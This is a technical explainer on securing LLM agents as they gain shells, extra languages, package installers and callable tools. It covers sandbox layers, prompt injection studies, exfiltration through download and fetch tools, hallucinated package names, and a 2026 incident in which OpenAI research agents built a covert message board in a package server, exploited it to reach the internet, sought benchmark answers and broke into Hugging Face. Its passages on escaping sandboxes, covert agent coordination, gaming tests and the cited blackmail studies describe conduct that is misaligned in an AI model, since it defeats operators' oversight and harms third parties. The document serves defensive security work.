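# Security requirements for adding new execution languages and tools to an LLM agent

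## What a new language or tool adds to an agent's powers

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that acts on this text. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a web search or a database query. An execution tool runs code or commands that the model has written.

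Many agents began with one execution tool, a Python interpreter. Developers now commonly add a shell (the operating system's command line), other programming languages, package installers, database connections and utilities such as Git, which tracks versions of code. Each addition can make the agent more useful, but it can also increase the damage that a mistake or an attacker could do. The increase can range from nothing to much more than the name of the new language suggests.

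### From the model's text to a running process

The harness is the software around the model that receives, checks and carries out the model's requests. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is a convenient example because its code is public and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a single command through the whole loop.

The harness starts by sending the model a set of instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The entry for the shell tool gives its name, a short description and the fields that the model may fill in: a command, a working directory and a time limit. Suppose the user has asked for a diagram in the project's README file. The model has to see the file first, so it produces a structured request, which in simplified form looks like this:

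```text
tool:       shell
command:    cat README.md
directory:  /home/ana/project
call id:    call_01
```

The request to run `cat`, a program that prints files, is only text until the harness acts on it. The harness reads the request and, if it allows the command, has the operating system start `cat`. The resulting process has a user account, a view of the disk and possibly a network connection. It prints the file and exits. The harness labels the output with the request's call id, appends it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes an ordinary message to the user instead of another request.

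According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". This helps security because every effect has to pass through software that somebody wrote and can change. Who controls that software depends on the tool. For its `bash` tool, Anthropic publishes only the format of the request, and the customer's application runs the command. For its code execution tool, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers. The model requests both in much the same way, but the customer is responsible for confining the code in the first case and Anthropic in the second.

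Codex also gives the model a written description of its sandbox, the environment that limits what a command can reach. The description covers which folders are writable, whether there is network access, and when to ask the user, but it doesn't enforce any of these rules. Pirch and colleagues found similar guidance in the agents they studied, and point out that later text in the conversation can override it. The contents of README.md also enter the conversation after the guidance, so they could override it too.

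### Why the harness treats the model's code as untrusted

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) lists badly worded requests among the causes of dangerous actions, along with long conversations in which the context gradually shifts the agent's behaviour. If a user asks an agent to "clear out the old builds", the agent may write a command that deletes more builds than the user meant.

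In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiting tool that asks a model to score job applications. One applicant's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database can never interpret the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to assume the worst case, that the attacker can use the agent's tools directly.

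*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also kept it out of its final answer to the user. In one kind of scenario, the attack had to make a coding agent insert a backdoor instead of fixing a bug. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke.

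Those models are now old, and newer ones do better. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. It also reported that on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even 2% is a lot if an attacker can plant the same text where thousands of agents will read it. The success rate also depends on the agent's tools. VentureBeat reported that injection against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, while a single attempt on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards.

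Capable models may also reach the user's goal by a route the user would have forbidden. Chhabra and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which models with a goal and some autonomy resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage. A more ordinary example is a model that looks for another way to run a blocked command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides an official way to do this. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. That request goes through the normal permission process, and administrators can disable the option altogether.

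Pirch and colleagues conclude that the harness should treat the model as "a completely untrusted component", much as an operating system treats its users. They tried 16 attacks on each of four open-source agents that can install extra skills and act on a user's files and accounts. All 16 worked against OpenClaw, the best known of the four. Seven worked against IronClaw, a rewrite that aims mainly for security. IronClaw blocked five of the others, and the remaining four did not apply, mostly because it lacked the feature under attack, so leaving a tool out is also a defence.

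### Four places to put a restriction

A developer can restrict an execution tool at four points between the model's request and its effects.

| Place | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check before a command runs | The text of each proposed call, for any tool | What the program does after it starts |
| Language runtime | Single operations in one language, such as opening a file or contacting a host | Other programs, and machine code that bypasses the runtime |
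| Operating system | Files, connections and processes that a confined program or its children request, in any language | Tools outside the confined process, harmful use of permitted resources, flaws in the kernel |
| Separate machine | Everything inside the machine, including its kernel | Whatever the operator passes in or lets out |

Of these, only the permission check happens before the agent acts. In Claude Code it applies to shell commands, file edits, web requests and MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. A fixed rule, the user or a second model can make the decision. A rule that permits `python report.py` permits whatever report.py contains when the command runs. People tire of approving commands and stop reading them, a problem Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Willison described a case in August 2026 in which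 a second model, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, let a malicious process start and then blocked the command to stop it after Claude had noticed the compromise. For unattended agents, he advised relying on a sandbox with limited network access.

A runtime is the software that executes programs in a particular language. A sandbox enforced there is called an in-process sandbox because the guard and the guarded code share one process. The protection differs between two JavaScript runtimes, Deno and Node.js. According to Deno's *Security and permissions*, a Deno program starts with no access to files, the network, environment variables or other processes, and the operator can grant access selectively, down to one folder or one host. Node.js has a comparable permission system, but Node.js' *Permissions* describes it as a "seat belt" for trusted code, with no guarantee against malicious code.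 For example, a restricted Node.js program will follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) out of the folder to which the operator has confined it. Node.js permissions are therefore not enough on their own for code that a model wrote after reading a stranger's web page.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, sits below the runtime and controls programs' access to files, connections and new processes. The kernel features that enforce a sandbox differ between systems, but their limits apply equally to Python, a package installer, and a program that the agent compiled a minute ago. The usual gap is that the sandbox doesn't cover all of the agent's tools. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code says the user's files can be reached through file tools inside the Claude Code process or through the shell and the programs it starts. Claude Code's built-in sandbox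 confines only the shell and those programs. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox similarly covers its own shell tool but not MCP servers, which must enforce their own safeguards. A developer who adds a database through an MCP server may therefore be adding it outside the sandbox.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, unlike a container, which shares the host's, so an attack on the virtual machine's kernel does not automatically reach the host. But the agent can still use whatever the operator connects to the virtual machine. Anthropic warns that any setup with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read, and that any setup with a writable project folder lets the agent alter the code in it.

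So no single place to enforce limits is enough. For untrusted code, Deno recommends combining its own permissions with an operating-system sandbox and a virtual machine. File limits and network limits also depend on each other. A hijacked agent can send out the user's access keys if its network access is unrestricted, and unrestricted file access lets it tamper with the system until it gains a network connection.

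### Syntax and authority

The syntax of a language is the set of rules for writing programs in it. Its authority, as used here, is what those programs can reach when they run: files, network addresses, other processes, and credentials such as passwords and access keys. The two are easy to confuse because a developer adds a tool by naming a language.

Imagine a container with Python, Node.js and Git installed, and a saved key with which Git can upload to a company's code repository. The harness offers a single tool, which runs Python. No other restriction applies. The model writes:

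```python
import subprocess
subprocess.run(["node", "build.js"])
subprocess.run(["git", "push"])
```

The second line runs a JavaScript program. The third uploads code to the company's repository with the saved key. Python only starts these two programs, but it could have started any other installed program, including the shell, so this "Python-only" agent already had the authority of everything in the container.

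If the developer later adds a JavaScript tool to the same container, under the same account, the model can write code more conveniently but gains no new authority. Copying a database password into the container could greatly increase what the agent can change, even though it adds no new language.

Child processes inherit limits set by the operating system, but generally not those set by a runtime. Deno therefore advises operators to treat permission to start processes as equivalent to full access, since a program that can start a second copy of Deno can start it with no limits. Permitting one trusted program by name is safer. But if the agent can also write to the folder containing that program, it can replace the program and run the replacement, even though each permission might look reasonable on its own.

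The distinction also helps identify restrictions that have no effect. Pirch and colleagues observe that moving functions out of an agent's core improves security only if the separated parts have fewer privileges and the core controls how they interact with it. Ten small tools that all run under one account, with access to the same files and keys, have the same authority as the one large tool they replaced.

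### Five questions for each addition

A language's name is a poor guide to the authority it gives an agent, so the same five questions apply to every addition, from a Python container to a database server.

1. What can it read? This includes environment variables and configuration files, where developers often keep keys, as well as the documents that the task needs.
2. What can it change? A writable project folder is usually the point of a coding agent. Write access to shell startup files or to folders of installed programs is more dangerous, because the user or another process may later run what the agent left there.
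3. Whom can it contact? Limits on outgoing connections are known as egress control. Permission to contact a large site such as github.com can be enough to let data out, since strangers can have accounts there too.
4. What else can it start? The answer takes in every program within reach, and whatever those programs can start in turn.
5. What else must be running to support it? Some tools need a background service, a proxy or a package server, and that supporting software has an authority of its own.

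The last question is the easiest to forget, but Docker, a common program for building and running containers, shows why it matters. The `docker` command mostly passes requests to a background service on the host. It does not work inside Claude Code's shell sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running it outside. Sandboxed code could instead be allowed to talk to the service directly, but Anthropic warns that this effectively gives the code access to the host system. Either way, the answers to the first four questions depend on a service that the agent's sandbox does not confine.

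## ChatGPT and Claude: hosted code interpreters that grew beyond Python

ChatGPT and Claude each have a code interpreter, which runs the model's code on the provider's servers instead of the user's computer. Both started with Python and later added Bash. The code runs in a container, so it can access only the files and network connections that the provider allows.

### Python only, until someone uploads another language

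OpenAI gave ChatGPT a Python interpreter in 2023. New Atlas reported that it ran in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment", with some disk space that lasted for the chat session. The interpreter could not access the internet or download packages, but users could upload files for it to work on.

Those files could also be programs. In *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*, Willison describes an April 2023 experiment with Deno, a JavaScript runtime that comes as a single executable file. He uploaded it and asked ChatGPT to unpack it. The model wrote a short Python program that extracted the file, made it executable and ran it. ChatGPT could then write JavaScript, save it with Python and run it with Deno. Lua, a small scripting language, took more work because Willison first had to find out the sandbox's Linux version and get a matching copy.

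JavaScript and Lua programs could run without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox. OpenAI's limits applied to the whole container, so these programs had access to the same files as Python programs and also had no network access. Deno has its own permissions, but even a Deno program with every permission would have had no internet connection.

Willison later added that ChatGPT often claimed it could not run uploaded programs, although it still could if the user persisted. The refusals came from the model, not the container, so they could not restrict the tool to Python. OpenAI would have gained little protection by having the operating system block uploaded programs, because Python code could already do anything the container allowed.

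### January 2026: a shell, ten more languages and a download tool

In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI had expanded the tool by January 2026, with no announcement that he could find. He learned what it could do by asking ChatGPT to try things. It could now run Bash commands directly rather than through Python. It also ran JavaScript with Node.js, and small test programs in Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++. Code in the container still could not make outbound network requests, but the installers pip and npm could fetch packages through a proxy that OpenAI runs.

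The model could also download files from the web with a new tool, `container.download`, which takes a web address and a file path and saves whatever is at the address to that path in the container. When Willison had it fetch a file from a server whose logs he could read, the logs showed a request from Microsoft's Azure cloud, identified as ChatGPT's.

A download tool can also send data out, because a web address can contain any text and the server that receives the request can record it. An attacker could plant an instruction telling the model to add the user's private details to an address on the attacker's server and then "download" the result. When Willison tried to get ChatGPT to build and fetch such an address, the tool blocked the request and reported that the address had not been viewed in the conversation before.

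This rule works because an attacker can plant a complete address in advance, but cannot include the user's secret in it without already knowing the secret. The model has access to the secret, but the tool rejects any address the model builds from it, because that address is new to the conversation. Ordinary software compares the addresses, so persuading the model does not help the attacker.

The error message also included an instruction to open the address with `web.run`, ChatGPT's browsing tool, so the protection depends on that tool being strict too. In Willison's tests, `web.run` accepted a short address the model had composed, but a filter blocked a longer one containing earlier messages from the chat. He thought the design was probably safe, but wanted to see it withstand testing by an experienced security researcher.

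Claude's web fetch tool has a similar rule, and in July 2026 Willison described a hole that Ayush Paul had found in it. The tool accepted addresses from the user, from search results and from links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker's site could offer a fixed link for each letter of the alphabet and spell out words from the sequence of links the agent followed. Paul's site obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, even though no single address contained any of them. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. Willison's January tests of ChatGPT did not cover this kind of attack.

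Fetching a page can also change data on the server, which designers of download tools may overlook. In September 2026 Willison discussed research by Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues into OpenAI agents that had used old public wikis as a message board while working on a web research benchmark with supposedly controlled web access. The agents made about 13,000 edits to one wiki in a week. On those wikis, an ordinary request to fetch a page could change content, which Willison thinks OpenAI had assumed was impossible.

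### Claude's dated versions

Anthropic sells a comparable tool to developers who build on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, each version has a date in its name, and developers choose a version by naming it in the request. The oldest, `code_execution_20250522`, ran only Python. In `code_execution_20250825`, Anthropic replaced it with two tools, one that runs Bash commands and one that views, creates and edits files. Claude now runs Python by writing the program to a file and starting it from Bash. Existing Python workflows kept working, but developers had to update any software that reads the results to handle a new format.

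`code_execution_20260120` keeps the Python interpreter's variables between requests and lets code in the sandbox call the developer's other tools. `code_execution_20260521` has the same runtime and only adds a note to the tool's description about a 90-second limit on each piece of Python code, so that Claude can plan long jobs.

The container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and 5 GiB of disk. It has no internet access, so Claude can use only the libraries and command-line programs that Anthropic installed beforehand. The memory and processor limits keep a runaway program from using too much of a server, but the confidentiality of an uploaded spreadsheet depends on the lack of internet access and on how well Anthropic isolates each container from the host and from other containers.

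Each request gets a new container unless the developer passes back the identifier of an earlier one. Anthropic saves the state of an idle container after about five minutes and can restore it until 30 days after the container was created. This helps with long projects, but anything a hijacked agent leaves in the container will still be there when the next request reuses it. Anthropic also ties containers to the developer's workspace, not to individual end users, so an application that serves many people must keep each user's containers separate.

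The container in Anthropic's Claude app has different limits. Since its launch in September 2025, it has been able to install Python and JavaScript packages and copy code from GitHub, though its allowlist of domains is very short (Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*). A security review of "Claude's code interpreter" would therefore have to establish which of the two containers it covers.

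Dated versions at least let developers decide when to accept a new ability, a choice ChatGPT's users didn't have. By August 2026, Willison had found that package installation no longer worked in ordinary ChatGPT chats, and he complained again about the lack of a changelog.

Even with dated tool versions, a developer who asks only for web search can end up with an agent that also executes code. Newer versions of Claude's web search filter results with code before the model reads them, and Anthropic sets up the necessary container automatically. Symfony's *Anthropic server tools*, written for users of a PHP framework, says this starts with the search version dated 9 February 2026. If the application already has its own shell tool, the agent then has two places to run code, and Anthropic warns that Claude can pick the wrong one or act as if they shared files. Anthropic suggests explaining the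 difference in the agent's instructions, which should reduce mix-ups but does not restrict either tool.

### When code in the sandbox can call other tools

Anthropic calls this ability programmatic tool calling, and Anthropic first offered it as a public beta in November 2025. Suppose a company wants to know which of 20 employees have gone over their expense budgets. With ordinary tool calls, Claude requests one person's expenses, reads them, requests the next person's, and so on. With programmatic calls it can write one program, which in simplified form looks like this:

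```python
for person in team:
    expenses = await get_expenses(person)
    if sum(expenses) > budget[person]:
        print(person)
```

The program calls `get_expenses` like an ordinary function, but the software that handles the call is outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* explains that the API pauses when the program reaches that line and sends a tool request to the developer's application. The application looks up the expenses and returns them, and the program continues. Claude sees only what the program prints, which Anthropic says reduces hundreds of kilobytes to a few lines in this example. On web research benchmarks such as BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, the technique improved performance by 11% on average and used 24% fewer input tokens, the units in which models read text.

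The container still has no internet access, but its code can now reach the company's expense system. The developer's application makes the connection and keeps the password, so code in the sandbox cannot steal it, but that code can still do everything that `get_expenses` permits. If the developer also makes an email tool callable, a program in the container can send email even though the container is offline.

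Prompt injection becomes harder in one respect, because the program treats any instructions a stranger has hidden in an expense description as data, and Claude reads them only if the program prints them. But Claude can't notice a problem halfway through, so a mistaken loop may change all 20 records before Claude sees any output.

The developer's application therefore has to do the checks. Each call still reaches it as a separate request, which the developer can match to the code that produced it. The application can refuse a call, limit how many calls one program may make, or ask a person for approval first, although few people would read 20 requests in a row carefully.

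On Anthropic's API, code can call a tool only if the developer includes a field called `allowed_callers` in the tool's definition. A tool that looks up one record is a better candidate for this than one that sends messages or deletes things. According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, the API rejects any attempt to make the tools for controlling a computer or a browser callable from code.

### ChatGPT Work and outside communication

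OpenAI allowed much broader network access in ChatGPT Work, an agent for long office tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (9 July 2026), the agent can connect to email, calendars, Slack, Google Drive and other systems, and work for hours with little supervision. Willison found that the cloud version's code environment can contact the internet. Users can restrict it to a list of domains, but it appeared to allow all domains by default. OpenAI had kept internet access off by default when it added it to the cloud version of Codex in June 2025. Willison quoted OpenAI's warning at the time, which listed prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware among the risks.

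Work also has a full Chrome browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent can fill in fields on public websites and combine what it does there with information from connected apps, pausing when it needs confirmation. Work can also build and publish websites. When Willison asked it to list its tools, it listed 223, including six from MCP servers he had connected.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A prompt injection in a web page can make such an agent collect the user's data and send it out, but the theft fails if any of the three is missing. In ChatGPT Work, private data can come from a connected mailbox and untrusted content from a web page or an incoming message, and the agent can send data out through the browser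 or ordinary code. In August 2026, Willison pointed out that Work combines all three and asked OpenAI how it protects these sessions against prompt injection.

The three do not have to be present in the same session. ChatGPT Work keeps its files between sessions, and Willison found that running sessions could see each other's changes immediately. A session that reads a hostile web page could leave a file containing instructions, and a later session with access to the user's email could read that file. Ordinary ChatGPT chats each start with a fresh set of files, so instructions cannot pass between them this way.

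OpenAI lets administrators of business and university accounts restrict network access and connected tools, and its auto-review feature has a model check important actions before they happen. In August 2026, Anthropic published results for a comparable reviewer in Claude Code, which Willison summarised. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command slipped into their session, while the automatic reviewer would have blocked 89%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with the reviewer on. These are strong results, and an automatic reviewer seems clearly better than a tired person. Willison still worried about the 11% the reviewer would have missed, and about harmful software hidden in a package that looks like a normal part of the job.

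He considers outside communication the easiest of the three to remove without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI offers this as Lockdown Mode, which reached ChatGPT users in June 2026. It uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement to limit outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was not meant for everyone because it removes some functionality. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker trying to steal data.

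### Comparing the steps

| Step | What it added | Change in authority |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Python without network access | The model's code could read and change uploaded files |
| Willison's uploads, 2023 | Deno and Lua | None |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | Bash and ten more languages | Almost none |
| ChatGPT, January 2026 | Download tool | Files from web addresses already seen in the conversation |
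| Claude, `20250825` | Bash and file editing | Little, since Python can normally start programs and edit files |
| Claude, `20260120` | Lasting variables, tool calls from code | Whatever the callable tools can do |
| Claude, `20260521` | A note about a time limit | None |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Internet access, browser, connected apps, shared files | Apparently any website by default, plus the user's connected accounts |

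A tenth language adds little where arbitrary code already runs. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, Willison (2026) found that the block on general internet access applied to both Python and other user code.

The claim holds only if the restrictions are enforced outside the language, since rules enforced inside the Python interpreter would not apply to a Lua program. A filter or reviewer that looks for dangerous Python code also has to recognise the equivalents in every language the developer adds. Installed software can also have privileges that an uploaded program would lack, such as a saved key or permission to run as an administrator.

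The risk a network route adds depends on how open it is and what it connects. ChatGPT's download tool, which is limited to known addresses, adds far less risk than Work's apparently open connection. An agent with full internet access but no private data has no secrets to leak, though the wiki episode shows that it can still be a nuisance to other people. Claude's container has no direct network connection, but its code could still send data out if it could call an email tool.

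Many languages come with a package installer. Adding Node.js to an offline container changes almost nothing about its security, but making `npm install` work there means giving the container access to code written by strangers.

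## Package installers and OpenAI's July 2026 sandbox failure

A package installer downloads code that other people have published and adds it to a project. JavaScript has npm, Python has pip, Rust has Cargo, and Go has the `go` command. All four depend on a network service to deliver the code.

A single install request can bring in many packages, because packages depend on other packages. In January 2026, Willison asked ChatGPT to install a fun package from npm. ChatGPT chose `cowsay`, which draws a talking cow in text, and npm added 41 packages. Installers fetch packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm's own registry for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish on either one, and neither reviews first-time uploads.

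### Code that runs during installation

Some installers run a package's code while installing or building it, often to compile parts written in another language. Malicious code in a package can therefore run before the agent writes any code that uses the package.

| Installer | Package code that can run during installation or building | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Install scripts | Version 12 blocks them by default; older versions need `--ignore-scripts` |
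| pip | Build code in source distributions | `--only-binary :all:` |
| Cargo | Build scripts and procedural macros | No standard switch, so build in a sandbox |
| Go | None, by design | Nothing to set |

npm ran install scripts automatically for sixteen years. Version 12, which came out on 8 July 2026, blocks them unless the project has approved the package. According to Stephane Robert's blog, pnpm, a rival installer, had made the same change eighteen months earlier.

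Ignoring scripts did not fully prevent a package from running programs during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) describes how a package can name a Git repository as a dependency, and how a settings file in that repository could make npm run another program in place of Git. Version 12 therefore also refuses Git dependencies and downloads from arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them.

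npm records the approved packages in `package.json`, a file in the project folder. A coding agent can normally edit that file or run the approval command itself. The new default protects against a package that nobody has looked at, but a hijacked agent can approve whatever it likes. If a person is supposed to approve scripts, the operator has to enforce that somewhere the agent can't write.

The danger with pip comes from source distributions, which pip builds by running code from the package. According to pip's *Secure installs*, the option `--only-binary :all:` refuses them, so pip accepts only wheels, which are archives built in advance. The `--require-hashes` option makes pip compare every download with a hash in the project's requirements file. A matching hash means that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but the file may have been malicious from the start. If the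 agent writes the requirements file, it can record a malicious package's hash too.

Both installers also depend on a trustworthy package server. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-13346*, a flaw in pip let a malicious package index write files to arbitrary locations on disk, even when pip was installing wheels. A malicious package alone could not do this.

Cargo compiles and runs a package's build script before it compiles the package. Procedural macros, which generate Rust code, run during compilation. Many ordinary Rust packages need one or the other, so an operator can't simply forbid them.

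Go's designers avoided this problem. According to the Go Blog, an explicit goal was that neither fetching nor building a package should run its code, even if the code is malicious. By default, the `go` command also supports only Git and Mercurial for version control, because each additional program would give attackers more code to exploit.

This protection ends when the program starts. Go's threat model generally doesn't treat running malicious code as a security problem, because it assumes users understand what they are running. That is a poor assumption for an agent, which may install a package, build a program and run its tests within a minute.

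Python packages can also run code after installation, both when a program imports them and at two points each time Python starts, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code*. In March 2026, a malicious release of litellm, a library for calling language models, included a start-up file that sent cloud credentials to an attacker whenever Python ran. A wheel can contain such a file, so refusing source distributions doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

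Blocking install scripts is most useful when installation runs with more permissions than later commands. For example, a developer might install packages on a laptop full of saved keys, then run the finished program in a container. If an agent does both in one sandbox, with the same files and network access, a malicious package can do the same harm when the agent uses it, even if its install script was blocked.

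### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register an invented name and wait for an agent to install it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, using programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They took package names from any install commands, also asked each model which packages were needed, and compared the names with the registries' lists from January 2024. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a nonexistent package. The average rate was 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript.

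The models often repeated their mistakes. When the researchers ran 500 of the affected prompts ten more times each, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs. An attacker could find these names by asking similar questions.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest, and the overall rate was never typical of the best models. OpenAI's models averaged 5.2%, against 21.7% for the open ones. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same questions. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, so the leading models had barely improved on OpenAI's from 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one with downloadable weights, was no longer far behind. Every model now did worse in Python than in the other language tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had a rate of 5.1% in Python and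 1.7% in the other language.

All five models invented 104 names in common, so one malicious package could affect users of several companies' models. But only 25 of 2,282 invented names were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov also found at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Smaller models still hallucinate packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and found that on average 24.7% of the Python packages in their output did not exist. Retrieval, which looks up relevant information and adds it to the prompt, reduced this to 11.5%.

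A false package name is harder for a model to catch when it comes from the user's request. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) includes a prompt asking for help with an npm package that did not exist. The prompt fooled 16 of 17 models. The largest of them supplied an install command, a usage example and a security tip. So an attacker who can put a package name in a README file may not need the model to invent one.

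An agent can look up a name before installing it, which Churilov's test did not allow for. But as Spracklen and colleagues point out, the lookup will succeed if an attacker has already registered the name. A list of approved packages is a better check. Delaying the installation of new versions also helps, since it gives registries time to find malware. Since April 2026, pnpm has by default refused any version less than 24 hours old.

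### What a registry proxy does

Operators can enforce rules like these with a registry proxy, an internal server between the sandbox and the public registries. When pip requests a package, the proxy returns a stored copy or fetches one from PyPI. The sandbox's network rules allow connections only to the proxy.

The proxy behind ChatGPT's container works this way. These are three of the settings that ChatGPT reported to Willison, with the server's name and paths shortened:

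```text
PIP_INDEX_URL=https://reader:****@packages.internal/pypi-public/simple
NPM_CONFIG_REGISTRY=https://reader:****@packages.internal/npm-public
NETWORK=caas_packages_only
```

The first two settings send pip and npm to OpenAI's server instead of the public registries, and include the username `reader` and a password. The last seems to name the network policy. Other settings gave addresses for Go, Java, Rust and Docker packages, although the container had neither Rust nor Docker. Their names showed that the proxy software was Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog.

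The first two settings only tell the installers where to look, and code in the container can ignore them. The restriction has to come from network rules that block every other destination.

A proxy still delivers malicious packages unless the operator filters them out. It also has the internet access that the sandbox lacks, so a flaw in the proxy can give that access to code in the sandbox.

### How agents got out through OpenAI's package service

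OpenAI also used Artifactory in the research environment where it trains and tests models. In July 2026, agents in that environment used Artifactory to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August.

Each agent worked in its own container, with tools such as a shell, Python and a package installer. Many containers had no internet access but could reach Artifactory, and many shared one login for it. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a file for its training task left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the shared login let them write to Artifactory, so they could build a message board without exploiting any flaw.

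To reach the internet, agents had to exploit a flaw in Artifactory. It was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which a caller gets a server to make requests that the caller could not make directly. Agents first reached the internet this way on 26 May and later shared the technique on the message board. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model, which could benefit from the messages earlier models had left.

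OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of what the board meant |
| 27 June | An alert about a network scan, which staff traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a network route | On-call staff let the test continue |
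| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found an administrator account that agents had created | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked known weak points |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of Artifactory's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and agents regained internet access within 48 hours. They had also made a new message board, this time out of folder names. Artifactory let them create folders without logging in, so removing the shared login had not made the service read-only.

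On 9 July, an agent tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, and the agent went through Artifactory instead. The rule against direct connections had worked, but it didn't cover a connection that another server made for the agent.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents went looking for the answers, especially to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

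Between 10 and 13 July, agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials and further flaws to run code on 41 of the company's production servers. They downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems, some of which belonged to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not discover its part in the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

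Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI mostly agrees. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while its summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have".

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the research containers. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines, with two independent layers of network restrictions. Those runs are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, although some can use a service that provides stored copies of web content. OpenAI also expanded its use of software that monitors agents' reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that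 the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI also reported the flaws to JFrog. Willison noted that the release notes for a fixed version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

### Requirements for a supporting service

Any service that sandboxed agents can reach needs limits of its own, whether it supplies packages, web pages or something else.

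Agents should have read-only access to the service. This restriction must apply to every way in, including those that need no login, and must cover folder names as well as files. An operator should test it by trying to write from inside the sandbox, because an account's name doesn't prove that the account is read-only. OpenAI describes the shared login in its research containers as a "reader" credential, yet the agents used it to build their message board.

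Each session should also be separate, so that nothing one agent does in the service is visible to another. Many sessions can safely read from one fixed collection of packages, so they don't each need a full copy of PyPI. A cache that fetches packages on demand is riskier, because one session's request can change what the next session finds.

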